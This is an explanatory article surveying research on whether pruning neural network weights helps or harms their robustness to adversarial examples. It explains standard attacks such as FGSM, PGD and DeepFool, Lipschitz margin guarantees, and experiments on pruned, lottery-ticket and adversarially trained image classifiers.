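# How weight sparsity affects the adversarial robustness of neural networks

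## Pruning, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable values called weights, which are set during training so that the outputs match known examples. Pruning means setting many of those weights to zero, usually after training, to reduce the memory and computation the network needs. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small amount, often too small for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. A network is adversarially robust to the extent that such changes do not cause it to misclassify inputs. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether pruning helps or harms this robustness, partly because they use the same term for different measurements.

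### Pruning

Write a network's weights as a list θ of p numbers. A pruning mask m is a list of p zeros and ones, and the pruned network uses θ ⊙ m, the entry-by-entry product: a weight survives where the mask has a one and becomes zero where it has a zero. Weight sparsity, s, is the share of weights that are exactly zero. The compression ratio is the original weight count divided by the remaining count, which equals 1/(1 − s). For a network of one million weights:

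| Weight sparsity | Weights remaining | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 2× |
| 90% | 100,000 | 10× |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100× |

Sparsity percentages can be misleading near the top of the range, where a small increase can remove most of the remaining weights. Going from 90% to 99% sparsity, for example, removes nine in ten of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tested two ready-made sparse networks at 98.21% and 99.07% sparsity, which correspond to compression ratios of 56× and 108×.

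In principle, the best mask keeps at most p(1 − s) of a network's p weights, where s is the sparsity, and makes the training loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) as low as possible. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of pruning methods designed to preserve robustness, defines the problem this way and notes that it is combinatorial, so the usual gradient-based training cannot solve it directly. Practitioners use rules of thumb instead. The classic one is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values on the assumption that they affect the loss least.

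Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or, in a convolutional network, whole filters and channels. Convolutional networks are the standard design for images, and a filter is a small block of weights that slides across the picture. Structured pruning produces smaller matrices, which any chip can process faster. Unstructured pruning preserves performance better at the same sparsity, but it sets weights to zero without shrinking the matrices, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues, 21 offer unstructured pruning and 13 offer structured pruning, with some offering both.

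Pruning methods also differ in how they distribute the zeros across layers. Uniform sparsity removes the same share of weights from every layer. The alternative is to rank all the network's weights together and remove the lowest, in which case s applies only to the network as a whole and sparsity can vary greatly between layers. Two networks with 90% sparsity may therefore have quite different bottlenecks.

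Most studies train a network, prune it, and then retrain it so that the surviving weights make up for the missing ones. One-shot pruning does this once, while iterative pruning repeats the pruning and retraining in rounds, removing either a fixed number of weights or a fixed share of the remaining weights each time. Guo and colleagues removed a third of the surviving weights per round, which gives just over 91% sparsity after six rounds, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.088. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) found that one-shot pruning can give better clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed inputs) at low sparsity, while iterative pruning does better at high sparsity. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) links one-shot methods to layer collapse, in which a layer loses so many weights that it no longer passes on a usable signal and accuracy drops sharply. The choice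 may matter less for methods that aim at robustness, since Piras and colleagues report that the papers comparing the two found negligible differences. Retraining can use ordinary or adversarial examples, and a comparison is hard to interpret if it doesn't state which was used.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

A classifier F gives an input x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns x to class c. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid input within distance ε of x for which some class other than c scores highest. The perturbation budget ε is meaningful only once the distance measure is specified. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is its largest entry in absolute value. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary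 length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each number by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could spread the change evenly or concentrate it on a few pixels.

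*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such a faint change can matter. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average magnitude a and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × a × n. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is still ε, however large n is, so in a high-dimensional input many negligible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

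The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the whole network as if it were roughly linear and takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget, an operation written Π:

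x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

Measured robustness depends on how many steps the attack takes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the same CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, against several attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after single-step FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

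DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, with no fixed limit on its size. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the length of that perturbation is |f(x)| divided by the ℓ2 norm of w, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this to deep networks by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moving to the boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the predicted class changes. The procedure is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in their tests its perturbations were typically about a fifth the size of those from FGSM.

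AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in 2020, is an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for small perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. The ensemble includes different kinds of attack because PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made a failing PGD attack work. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for 13 of them, measured robust accuracy more than 10% below the reported figure.

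Attacks also serve as a training tool. Natural training minimises the loss on ordinary examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step, an attack, normally PGD, approximates the inner maximum, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the inputs the attack found. Because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For this reason, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, classes adversarial training as a method that improves robustness without guaranteeing it.

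### Two measures that can disagree

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can try every perturbation, so papers usually report accuracy under a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the higher the figure.

The other common measure is the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Researchers estimate the distance from each test input to the nearest misclassified point, then take the mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the length of the input vector, while Guo and colleagues leave distances unscaled and count an input the network already misclassifies as zero. With this measure too, a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is, because it misses closer misclassified points.

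The average size of the smallest fooling perturbation and the robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank two networks in opposite orders, even with perfect attacks. For example, suppose the smallest perturbations that fool network A on four test images have lengths 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 4.0, while those for network B are all 0.8. A has the larger average, 1.3 against 0.8, but at a budget of 0.5 its robust accuracy is 25% and B's is 100%. A's average is higher only because of the one image that takes a perturbation of 4.0 to fool.

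A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. The total area under it is the average smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, with inputs that are already misclassified counted as zero. FGSM and PGD need a separate run for each budget, but Piras and colleagues note that an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation produces the entire curve in a single run.

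Measures of robustness can disagree about whether pruning helps. Guo and colleagues compared a small digit-recognition network, LeNet-300-100, with a version pruned to 98.21% sparsity. Pruning raised accuracy under FGSM from 26.6% to 38.2%, which indicates more robustness, but lowered the average perturbation that DeepFool needed from 1.39 to 1.11, which indicates less. The conflict could come from the norm, since their FGSM test used an ℓ∞ budget and DeepFool measures ℓ2 length. It could also come from the weakness of a one-step attack or from the way the distances spread across images, and these two results alone are not enough to tell which. In the same comparison, a convolutional network, LeNet-5, did worse on both measures when pruned to 99.07% sparsity than it did unpruned.

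### Norms, Lipschitz constants and the margin guarantee

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable. Proving that it is robust at a given input requires a limit on how fast its scores can change, and this limit depends on the size of the weights.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights. The Frobenius norm of W is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it measures the total size of the weights regardless of how they are arranged. An operator norm is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If length is measured in ℓ2, the operator norm is called the spectral norm and equals the largest singular value of W (the singular values are the factors by which W stretches vectors along its principal directions). If length is measured in ℓ∞, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W.

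How much a weight matrix can stretch an input depends on where its nonzero entries are, as well as on their values. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) contain the same numbers, so they are equally sparse and both have Frobenius norm 5. But the spectral norm is 4 for the first and 5 for the second, and the ℓ∞ operator norm is 4 for the first and 7 for the second. Pruning can also reduce the total weight without reducing the largest stretch. For example, deleting the 3 from the first matrix lowers its Frobenius norm from 5 to 4 but leaves its spectral norm at 4.

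For a whole network F, the corresponding quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant has to satisfy this only in some region, such as a small ball around one image. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, recall. An upper bound is easy to get: the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the constants of its links. A linear layer contributes its operator norm, and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, contributes at most 1.

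The product is usually far too large, because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) computed a bound for an ordinary small network using a refined version of this product. The bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

The guarantee itself takes only a few lines. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class, and let L now be a Lipschitz constant for every score difference F_y − F_j. A perturbation δ can lower such a difference by at most L‖δ‖, so

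F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive, and class y stays ahead of class j, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the difference in their scores divided by L. This difference is smallest for the runner-up class, and we call it the margin. No perturbation smaller than margin/L can change the prediction. If we know only the ℓ2 constant of the full list of scores and use it as L, the safe radius is margin/(√2·L), because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the list does. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the bound in this form.

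Suppose the scores are 7, 4 and 1 and the score differences have Lipschitz constant 6. The margin is 3, so no perturbation shorter than 3/6 = 0.5 can change the prediction. If the constant is overestimated 40-fold, at 240, the same calculation certifies a radius of only 0.0125, even though the network is equally robust. A large Lipschitz bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

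A small Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee robustness, because the safe radius depends just as much on the margin. Halving every score halves both the margin and L, which leaves the safe radius unchanged. Evidence that pruning reduces L therefore supports a claim of greater robustness only if the margins did not shrink along with it. The guarantee also covers only stability, so a network that misclassifies x will stay wrong throughout the certified radius.

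### The disputed pattern

In many experiments, robustness holds steady or rises slightly as weights are pruned, then drops steeply once few enough remain. In others, it declines from the start. In 2018, Guo and colleagues already cited two other groups that had reached opposite conclusions from experiments on pruned networks. There are four competing explanations for these conflicting results.

Guo and colleagues argue that moderate sparsity itself makes deep networks more robust, and that only over-pruning does harm. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn from ordinary examples learned nothing useful from strong adversarial ones, which suggests that robustness needs more weights, and so more capacity to represent complex functions, than accuracy does. In *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) attribute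 the harm from over-pruning to lost capacity rather than to sparsity itself, because networks that grew sparser while keeping the same number of nonzero weights matched or beat dense ones up to a point. Barsbey and colleagues argue that networks whose strength is concentrated in a few neurons or singular values, which compress well, are fragile whether or not they are pruned.

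## The view that moderate sparsity makes networks more robust

Trained networks usually have far more weights than their task requires, and engineers can often delete over 90% of them without losing clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues, citing Occam's razor, suggested that deleting some of this surplus also makes a network more robust, because it limits how strongly the network can amplify a small change in its input. Their experiments used naturally trained networks. Later studies tested the claim on adversarially trained networks and found smaller, less consistent gains.

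### Networks trained on ordinary examples

Guo and colleagues pruned four networks. Two of them, LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5, classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. LeNet-300-100 has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network. The other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One is a 14-layer VGG-style network, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the other is ResNet-32, which has shortcut connections that skip some of the layers. Before pruning, the four networks had average clean accuracies of 98.20%, 99.11%, 93.01% and 92.89%, respectively.

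For each design, they trained dense networks from ten random starting points and pruned them in the rounds described earlier, retraining on ordinary examples after each round. They removed the same share of weights from every layer of the MNIST networks, but left the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks dense because pruning those layers lowers clean accuracy early in the process.

Guo and colleagues used four attacks to measure robustness as sparsity increased. With FGSM and a randomised variant of it, they measured accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. With DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for a small perturbation as an optimisation problem, they measured the average ℓ2 distance to a misclassified point. In all four networks, both accuracy and distance rose and then fell as sparsity increased. They plotted the results as curves but did not give the sparsity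 levels at which robustness peaked, so it is unclear how much sparsity counts as moderate.

Robustness could start to fall while clean accuracy was still close to its original level, and the ℓ2 distances in particular could drop sharply before accuracy did. An engineer who prunes until clean accuracy suffers may therefore go well past the sparsity at which robustness is best.

These curves show that, along this pruning path, sparser networks resisted these attacks better up to a point. They do not show that the zeros were the cause, because each round included retraining, and a network at 91% sparsity had gone through six more rounds of training than the dense network it started from. There are also doubts about the measurements. On some images, DeepFool's steps after the first had no effect on ResNet-32, which may reflect a weak attack more than a strong network. One reviewer of Guo and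 colleagues asked to see the ℓ∞ results at other budgets. Another could not reconcile the steep drop with the paper's proof, in which more sparsity always tightens the bound on the network's sensitivity. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to lost capacity, but their theorem does not account for capacity and their experiments do not measure it separately.

More recent support comes from Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. They wanted image classifiers that still work on kinds of image absent from training, so they trained on several kinds at once and compared the gradients that each kind produced for every weight. Their method tended to keep weights whose gradients agreed in sign and remove those whose gradients conflicted. On unseen kinds of image, the pruned networks were more accurate than dense ones at 40% sparsity and kept over 98% of the dense networks'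 accuracy at 80%. They also report greater robustness to adversarial perturbations. That gain may come more from which weights they removed than from how many, because gradient agreement plausibly affects robustness in its own right.

### Heavily pruned models

To see what happens far beyond the turning point, Guo and colleagues compared the two ready-made sparse networks described earlier with their dense originals. As noted earlier, LeNet-300-100 gained accuracy under FGSM but lost a fifth of its average DeepFool distance. LeNet-5's accuracy under FGSM fell from 78.9% to 67.9%, and its average DeepFool distance fell by more than a third, from 2.72 to 1.74.

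Guo and colleagues call this over-pruning and advise engineers to check robustness as well as accuracy when compressing a network this far. The comparison includes only one sparse network of each design, against ten in the main experiments, and no intermediate sparsities. It shows that very sparse networks can be fragile but doesn't narrow down where the turning point is.

### Zeros in the activations

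A network can also be sparse in its activations, the values its neurons output. Because of ReLU, many neurons output zero for any given image even if no weight is zero. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero. It changes from image to image, whereas pruned weights stay zero for every input.

Guo and colleagues raised activation sparsity in the two MNIST networks by adding a penalty to the training loss. In the table, each network's first row shows the version trained without the penalty, and activation sparsity refers to the neurons feeding the last layer.

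| Network | Activation sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25% | 28.6% | 1.32 | 98.20% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.92% | 39.9% | 1.59 | 98.27% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.22% | 21.0% | 1.14 | 97.96% |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26% | 73.9% | 2.78 | 99.11% |
| LeNet-5 | 97.54% | 77.3% | 3.17 | 99.19% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.64% | 67.4% | 2.08 | 99.10% |

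Both measures rise and then fall here too. In the last LeNet-5 row, robustness has clearly fallen before accuracy. Clean accuracy is within 0.01 points of the original, but the DeepFool distance is a quarter smaller.

Three settings per network give only a rough curve, and it is not entirely clear what Guo and colleagues penalised. They describe a penalty on the activations in their account of the experiment, but mention a penalty on the weights in their conclusion. A weight penalty would shrink the weights as well as silence neurons, so the table could not separate the two effects. Either way, the figures are about activations and cannot be pooled with the evidence on pruning.

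### Linear classifiers behave differently

Guo and colleagues ran the same pruning procedure on linear classifiers, which score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. Sparsity made these classifiers more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but not to ℓ2 attacks.

This is because the damage an ℓ∞ attack can do to a weighted sum grows, as explained earlier, with the sum of the weights' absolute values. An ℓ2 attack concentrates on the pixels with large weights, and its damage grows with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, if a classifier has one weight of 10 and a hundred weights of 0.1, the absolute values sum to 20, and the square root of the sum of squares is about 10.05. Deleting the hundred small weights brings both figures to 10. If the classifier's scores hardly change, fooling it now requires an ℓ∞ perturbation nearly twice as large, but an ℓ2 perturbation of almost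 the same size as before.

The measurements fit this. In one test, the dense classifier distinguished ones from sevens with 99.17% accuracy. Sixteen rounds of pruning raised its sparsity to 99.74%, leaving about two of its 784 weights. Accuracy under FGSM, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, tended to improve with sparsity until clean accuracy fell. In the first round, the average DeepFool distance fell from 2.010 to 2.001, and the Carlini–Wagner distance from 2.315 to 2.306. These drops were about half a percent, but they came long before clean accuracy declined. Classifiers for all ten digits behaved similarly.

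Guo and colleagues describe it as a surprising advantage of deep networks that, unlike linear models, they became more robust under both norms. The linear case therefore cannot explain the ℓ2 result for deep networks.

Sparsity in a linear step can help against ℓ2 attacks under other conditions. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares two ways of summarising an input before it reaches a classifier. Principal component analysis (PCA) builds each summary feature as a weighted sum of all the input values, and sparse PCA gives most of those values a weight of zero. The paper derives exact robustness guarantees for linear classifiers on top of sparse features, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. In its experiments, which used a small nonlinear network on top, the sparse features were also more robust than ordinary PCA features to attacks with and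 without access to the model's internals, at competitive clean accuracy. These results do not contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who deleted weights from a classifier already trained to use them, whereas sparse PCA builds the zeros into the feature extractor from the outset.

### Pruning adversarially trained networks

Naturally trained networks have so little robustness that a gain on them may be of little use to anyone who needs a robust network. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested pruning on adversarially trained networks. They report that sparsity "will not hurt but improve robustness".

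They trained each dense network against ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, pruned it in one shot, retrained it adversarially, and tested it against 100-step PGD at the same budget. They tried two structured pruning rules and two unstructured magnitude rules, one applied uniformly to every layer and the other to the whole network at once. The table gives robust accuracy for the whole-network magnitude rule, which preserved performance best overall. The Tiny-ImageNet figures are low because it is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

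| Network and data | Dense | 30% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 46.56% | 49.64% | 47.09% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.68% | 44.24% | 43.51% | 44.36% |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.26% | 43.40% | 42.88% | 36.85% |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.43% | 15.82% | 16.12% | 17.26% |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.65% | 20.52% | 19.92% | 18.65% |

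The study's best evidence for this view comes from ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy rises with each increase in sparsity, and at 90% sparsity it is nearly three points higher than the dense network's. Clean accuracy also stays slightly above the dense network's.

The results on CIFAR-10 are much less favourable. Across all four pruning rules, Wang and colleagues report 31 pruned networks on that dataset, and only four have higher robust accuracy than the dense original. All four are versions of ResNet18, and the largest gain is about half a point. "Will not hurt" fairly describes many of the CIFAR-10 results at 30% and 60% sparsity, where robust accuracy often falls by a point or less, but "improve" does not. On Tiny-ImageNet, 14 of 19 pruned networks have higher robust accuracy than the dense original.

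Differences of half a percentage point are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. For each network, they chose the result with the highest sum of clean and robust accuracy. They also estimated the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools each network, which sometimes moved in the opposite direction from robust accuracy. When they removed 90% of the weights in every layer of DenseNet-BC, robust accuracy fell from 44.26% to 36.68%, while the average perturbation rose from 1.11 to 2.00.

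### Winning tickets under adversarial training

In the lottery-ticket procedure, researchers train a dense network, delete its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training, and train the resulting sparse network. If it does as well as the dense network, they call it a winning ticket.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Frankle and Carbin, introduced the idea for natural training and found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. The same subnetworks did far worse when they started from new random values. The procedure is useful for studying robustness because the sparse network restarts training, so its performance does not have to come from extra training of a finished dense network.

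Early studies disagreed about whether winning tickets exist under adversarial training. According to Wang and colleagues, Cosentino and colleagues obtained them from simple models in 2019 without harming robustness. The same year, *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, by Ye, Xu and colleagues, reported a search on MNIST that found none.

Wang and colleagues then found tickets in larger networks. They pruned in up to four rounds, training for only one epoch (one pass through the training data) before each, and then trained the resulting subnetworks adversarially. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

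| Weight sparsity | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 49.40% | 44.68% |
| 30% | 45.54% | 45.58% |
| 60% | 47.99% | 45.56% |
| 80% | 48.19% | 45.16% |
| 90% | 47.36% | 45.15% |
| 95% | 39.35% | 40.10% |

VGG16 behaves as the view predicts. It gains up to 0.9 points, stays level over a long range of sparsity, and collapses between 90% and 95%. Sparse ResNet18 never matches its dense version and does worse at 30% sparsity than at 80%, which no simple effect of sparsity would explain. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, tickets up to 90% sparsity stayed within 0.6 points of the dense networks.

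Gilles (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, a master's thesis at MIT, changed one step of the procedure by resetting the surviving weights to their values after 8 of the 160 training epochs rather than to their initial values. He trained two networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD with one, two, four or eight steps and tested each against the attack it had trained on. With two, four or eight steps, pruning could remove 74% of the weights from ResNet-20, and 96% from a version with layers eight times as wide, before robust accuracy fell below that of the dense network. Natural training gave the same limits. With one-step PGD, no subnetwork matched the dense network.

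Gilles acknowledges as weaknesses that he ran each setting only twice and used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. He also found only that sparse networks could match the dense one, which supports the claim that sparsity need not reduce robustness but only weakly supports the claim that it increases it. The wider network has 64 times as many weights as ResNet-20, so even at 96% sparsity it kept about two and a half times as many as the unpruned ResNet-20. A very large network can therefore still have plenty of capacity when most of its weights are zero.

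Wang and colleagues blame Ye and colleagues' failure on layer-by-layer pruning, which can turn small layers into bottlenecks, while Gilles blames it on resetting the weights to their initial values. Wang and colleagues' VGG16 tickets count against Gilles's explanation, since they started from initial values, but the shortfall of their ResNet18 tickets would fit it.

In these studies, robustness depends a good deal on which weights are kept. Gilles also deleted weights at random, at the same point in training, and these networks matched the dense one only at low sparsity. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) describes a method for picking sparse subnetworks that train much like the dense network. On MNIST, a subnetwork chosen this way with 1% of the weights had higher robust accuracy than a random one with 3%. On CIFAR-10, the chosen subnetworks reached accuracy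 comparable to the dense network's. The share of zeros alone does not seem to produce robustness, since random deletion should then have worked about as well.

### Inverse weights inheritance

Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs large networks seems to conflict with the claim that sparse networks are more robust. Wang and colleagues tried to reconcile the two with a training method called inverse weights inheritance, in which a large network inherits weights from a small one. They find a winning ticket, train it adversarially for 120 epochs, and copy its weights into the full network. They reset the pruned weights to their original random starting values, then train the full network adversarially for another 45 epochs or until it stops improving.

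On CIFAR-10, this raised VGG16's robust accuracy from 44.68% to between 46.98% and 47.59%, depending on the ticket's sparsity (80%, 90% or 95%) and the stopping rule. Longer training does not explain the gain, since the versions with the 45-epoch limit did as well as the others and trained for fewer epochs in total than an ordinary dense network on the fixed schedule, which got 240. ResNet18 changed little, reaching between 48.93% and 50.30%, compared with 49.40% for the ordinary version. On CIFAR-100, no change exceeded one percentage point.

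This process produces networks that are dense by the usual definition, which counts only weights that are exactly zero as sparse. Wang and colleagues call the networks sparse because their definition also includes weights close to zero. The VGG16 result is therefore direct evidence for a way of training large networks, but only indirect evidence for pruning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that weights nearer to zero make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They show that the weights of the inheriting networks cluster more tightly around zero than those of ordinary dense networks. But the inheriting networks also had a different starting point and training history, either of which could have produced the gain. Wang and colleagues also tried to impose sparsity on large networks directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss, and report that this failed. This was a more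 direct test of whether small weights cause robustness, so the failure counts against their explanation, though another penalty might have done better.

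## The view that robustness needs more weights than accuracy does

Correctly classifying an image is easier than correctly classifying every image within distance ε of it. If the harder task takes more weights, pruning should reduce robustness earlier and faster than it reduces clean accuracy, and moderate pruning should not improve robustness. Experiments on small networks support much of this, though some measure how hard a network is to train more than how many weights it needs.

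### Points and balls

Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes. A simple boundary can separate the data points, but separating the balls of radius ε around them may require a boundary that bends.

Three points on a plane are enough to show that robustness can need more weights than accuracy. Class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 0.5). The horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, each point becomes a square that extends 0.4 from the point along each axis. A straight line that passes above both A squares has a height of at least 0.4 midway between them, but B's square reaches down to 0.1, so no straight line separates the squares. A V-shaped boundary at height 0.5·|x − 2| − 0.15 does, because it dips between the two A squares.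 A ReLU network needs no hidden neurons for the straight line, but it can use two to compute |x − 2| as max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 2 − x).

The example shows that robustness can require more neurons than accuracy does. It doesn't show how many more, which theorems on parameter counts address, or that any particular network has too few. A network with far more weights than either accuracy or robustness requires could lose many of them and still form a robust decision boundary.

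### Width under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the width of a small convolutional network. The narrowest version had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a fully connected layer of 64 neurons. The small networks that learned nothing useful from adversarial training (PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3) gave every image the same label.

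*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers a possible reason. It estimates how many distinct features a network represents with and without adversarial training. In single-layer networks on MNIST, adversarial training lowered the number of features in narrow networks and raised it in wide ones. A narrow network may have to give up features it needs for ordinary classification.

Mądry and colleagues got these results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet and a version ten times as wide, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

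| Training | Test | Original width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Clean images | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Natural | PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | Clean images | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Widening a network tenfold multiplies the weights in most of its layers by about a hundred. Here it raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 2.1 points and its clean accuracy by much more. The average training loss on PGD examples fell from 1.11 to 0.0218, so the wide network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, but this fit did not carry over to new images. A shortage of weights is therefore unlikely to explain why its robust accuracy was only 45.8%.

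Size seems to matter less without adversarial training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), tested models from half to twice the normal size. Naturally trained models were most robust at an intermediate size, similar to what Guo and colleagues later found for sparsity. Adversarially trained models became more robust as they grew, with some exceptions under iterative attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, and suggests that their gradients had only become smaller. The evidence that robustness needs more weights therefore comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, while Guo and colleagues' evidence for sparsity comes from naturally trained ones.

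### One small network, two ways to reach it

A small network may fail under adversarial training because it can't represent a robust classifier, or because training doesn't find one that it can represent. Ye and colleagues ran experiments that help separate these explanations. They adversarially trained networks of several widths from scratch. They also removed whole filters from wider networks during adversarial training, until the layers had the same dimensions as the small networks' layers.

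The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For each pruned network, it gives the starting width that led to the highest robust accuracy.

| Network | Final width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% (from 8) |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% (from 8) |
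| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00% / 10.00% | 53.30% / 32.41% (from 4) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.52% / 38.01% (from 8) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% (from 16) |

Ones make up 11.35% of MNIST's test digits, and each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10's test images, so the networks with these scores had learned nothing. Yet networks with the same layers reached over 92% robust accuracy on MNIST when Ye and colleagues pruned them from larger ones. The small MNIST network therefore has enough weights to be robust, but it seems to need to be part of a larger network during training.

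Ye and colleagues found that the failed runs usually got stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. They tried seven ways of choosing the initial weights for the smallest MNIST network, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations ever succeeded, and even then the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned ones. Starting from a larger network's initial weights rarely helped either. Only one of seven such attempts at widths 1 and 2 worked. That network had width 2, took its initial weights from a network of width 8, and reached 90.19% robust accuracy.

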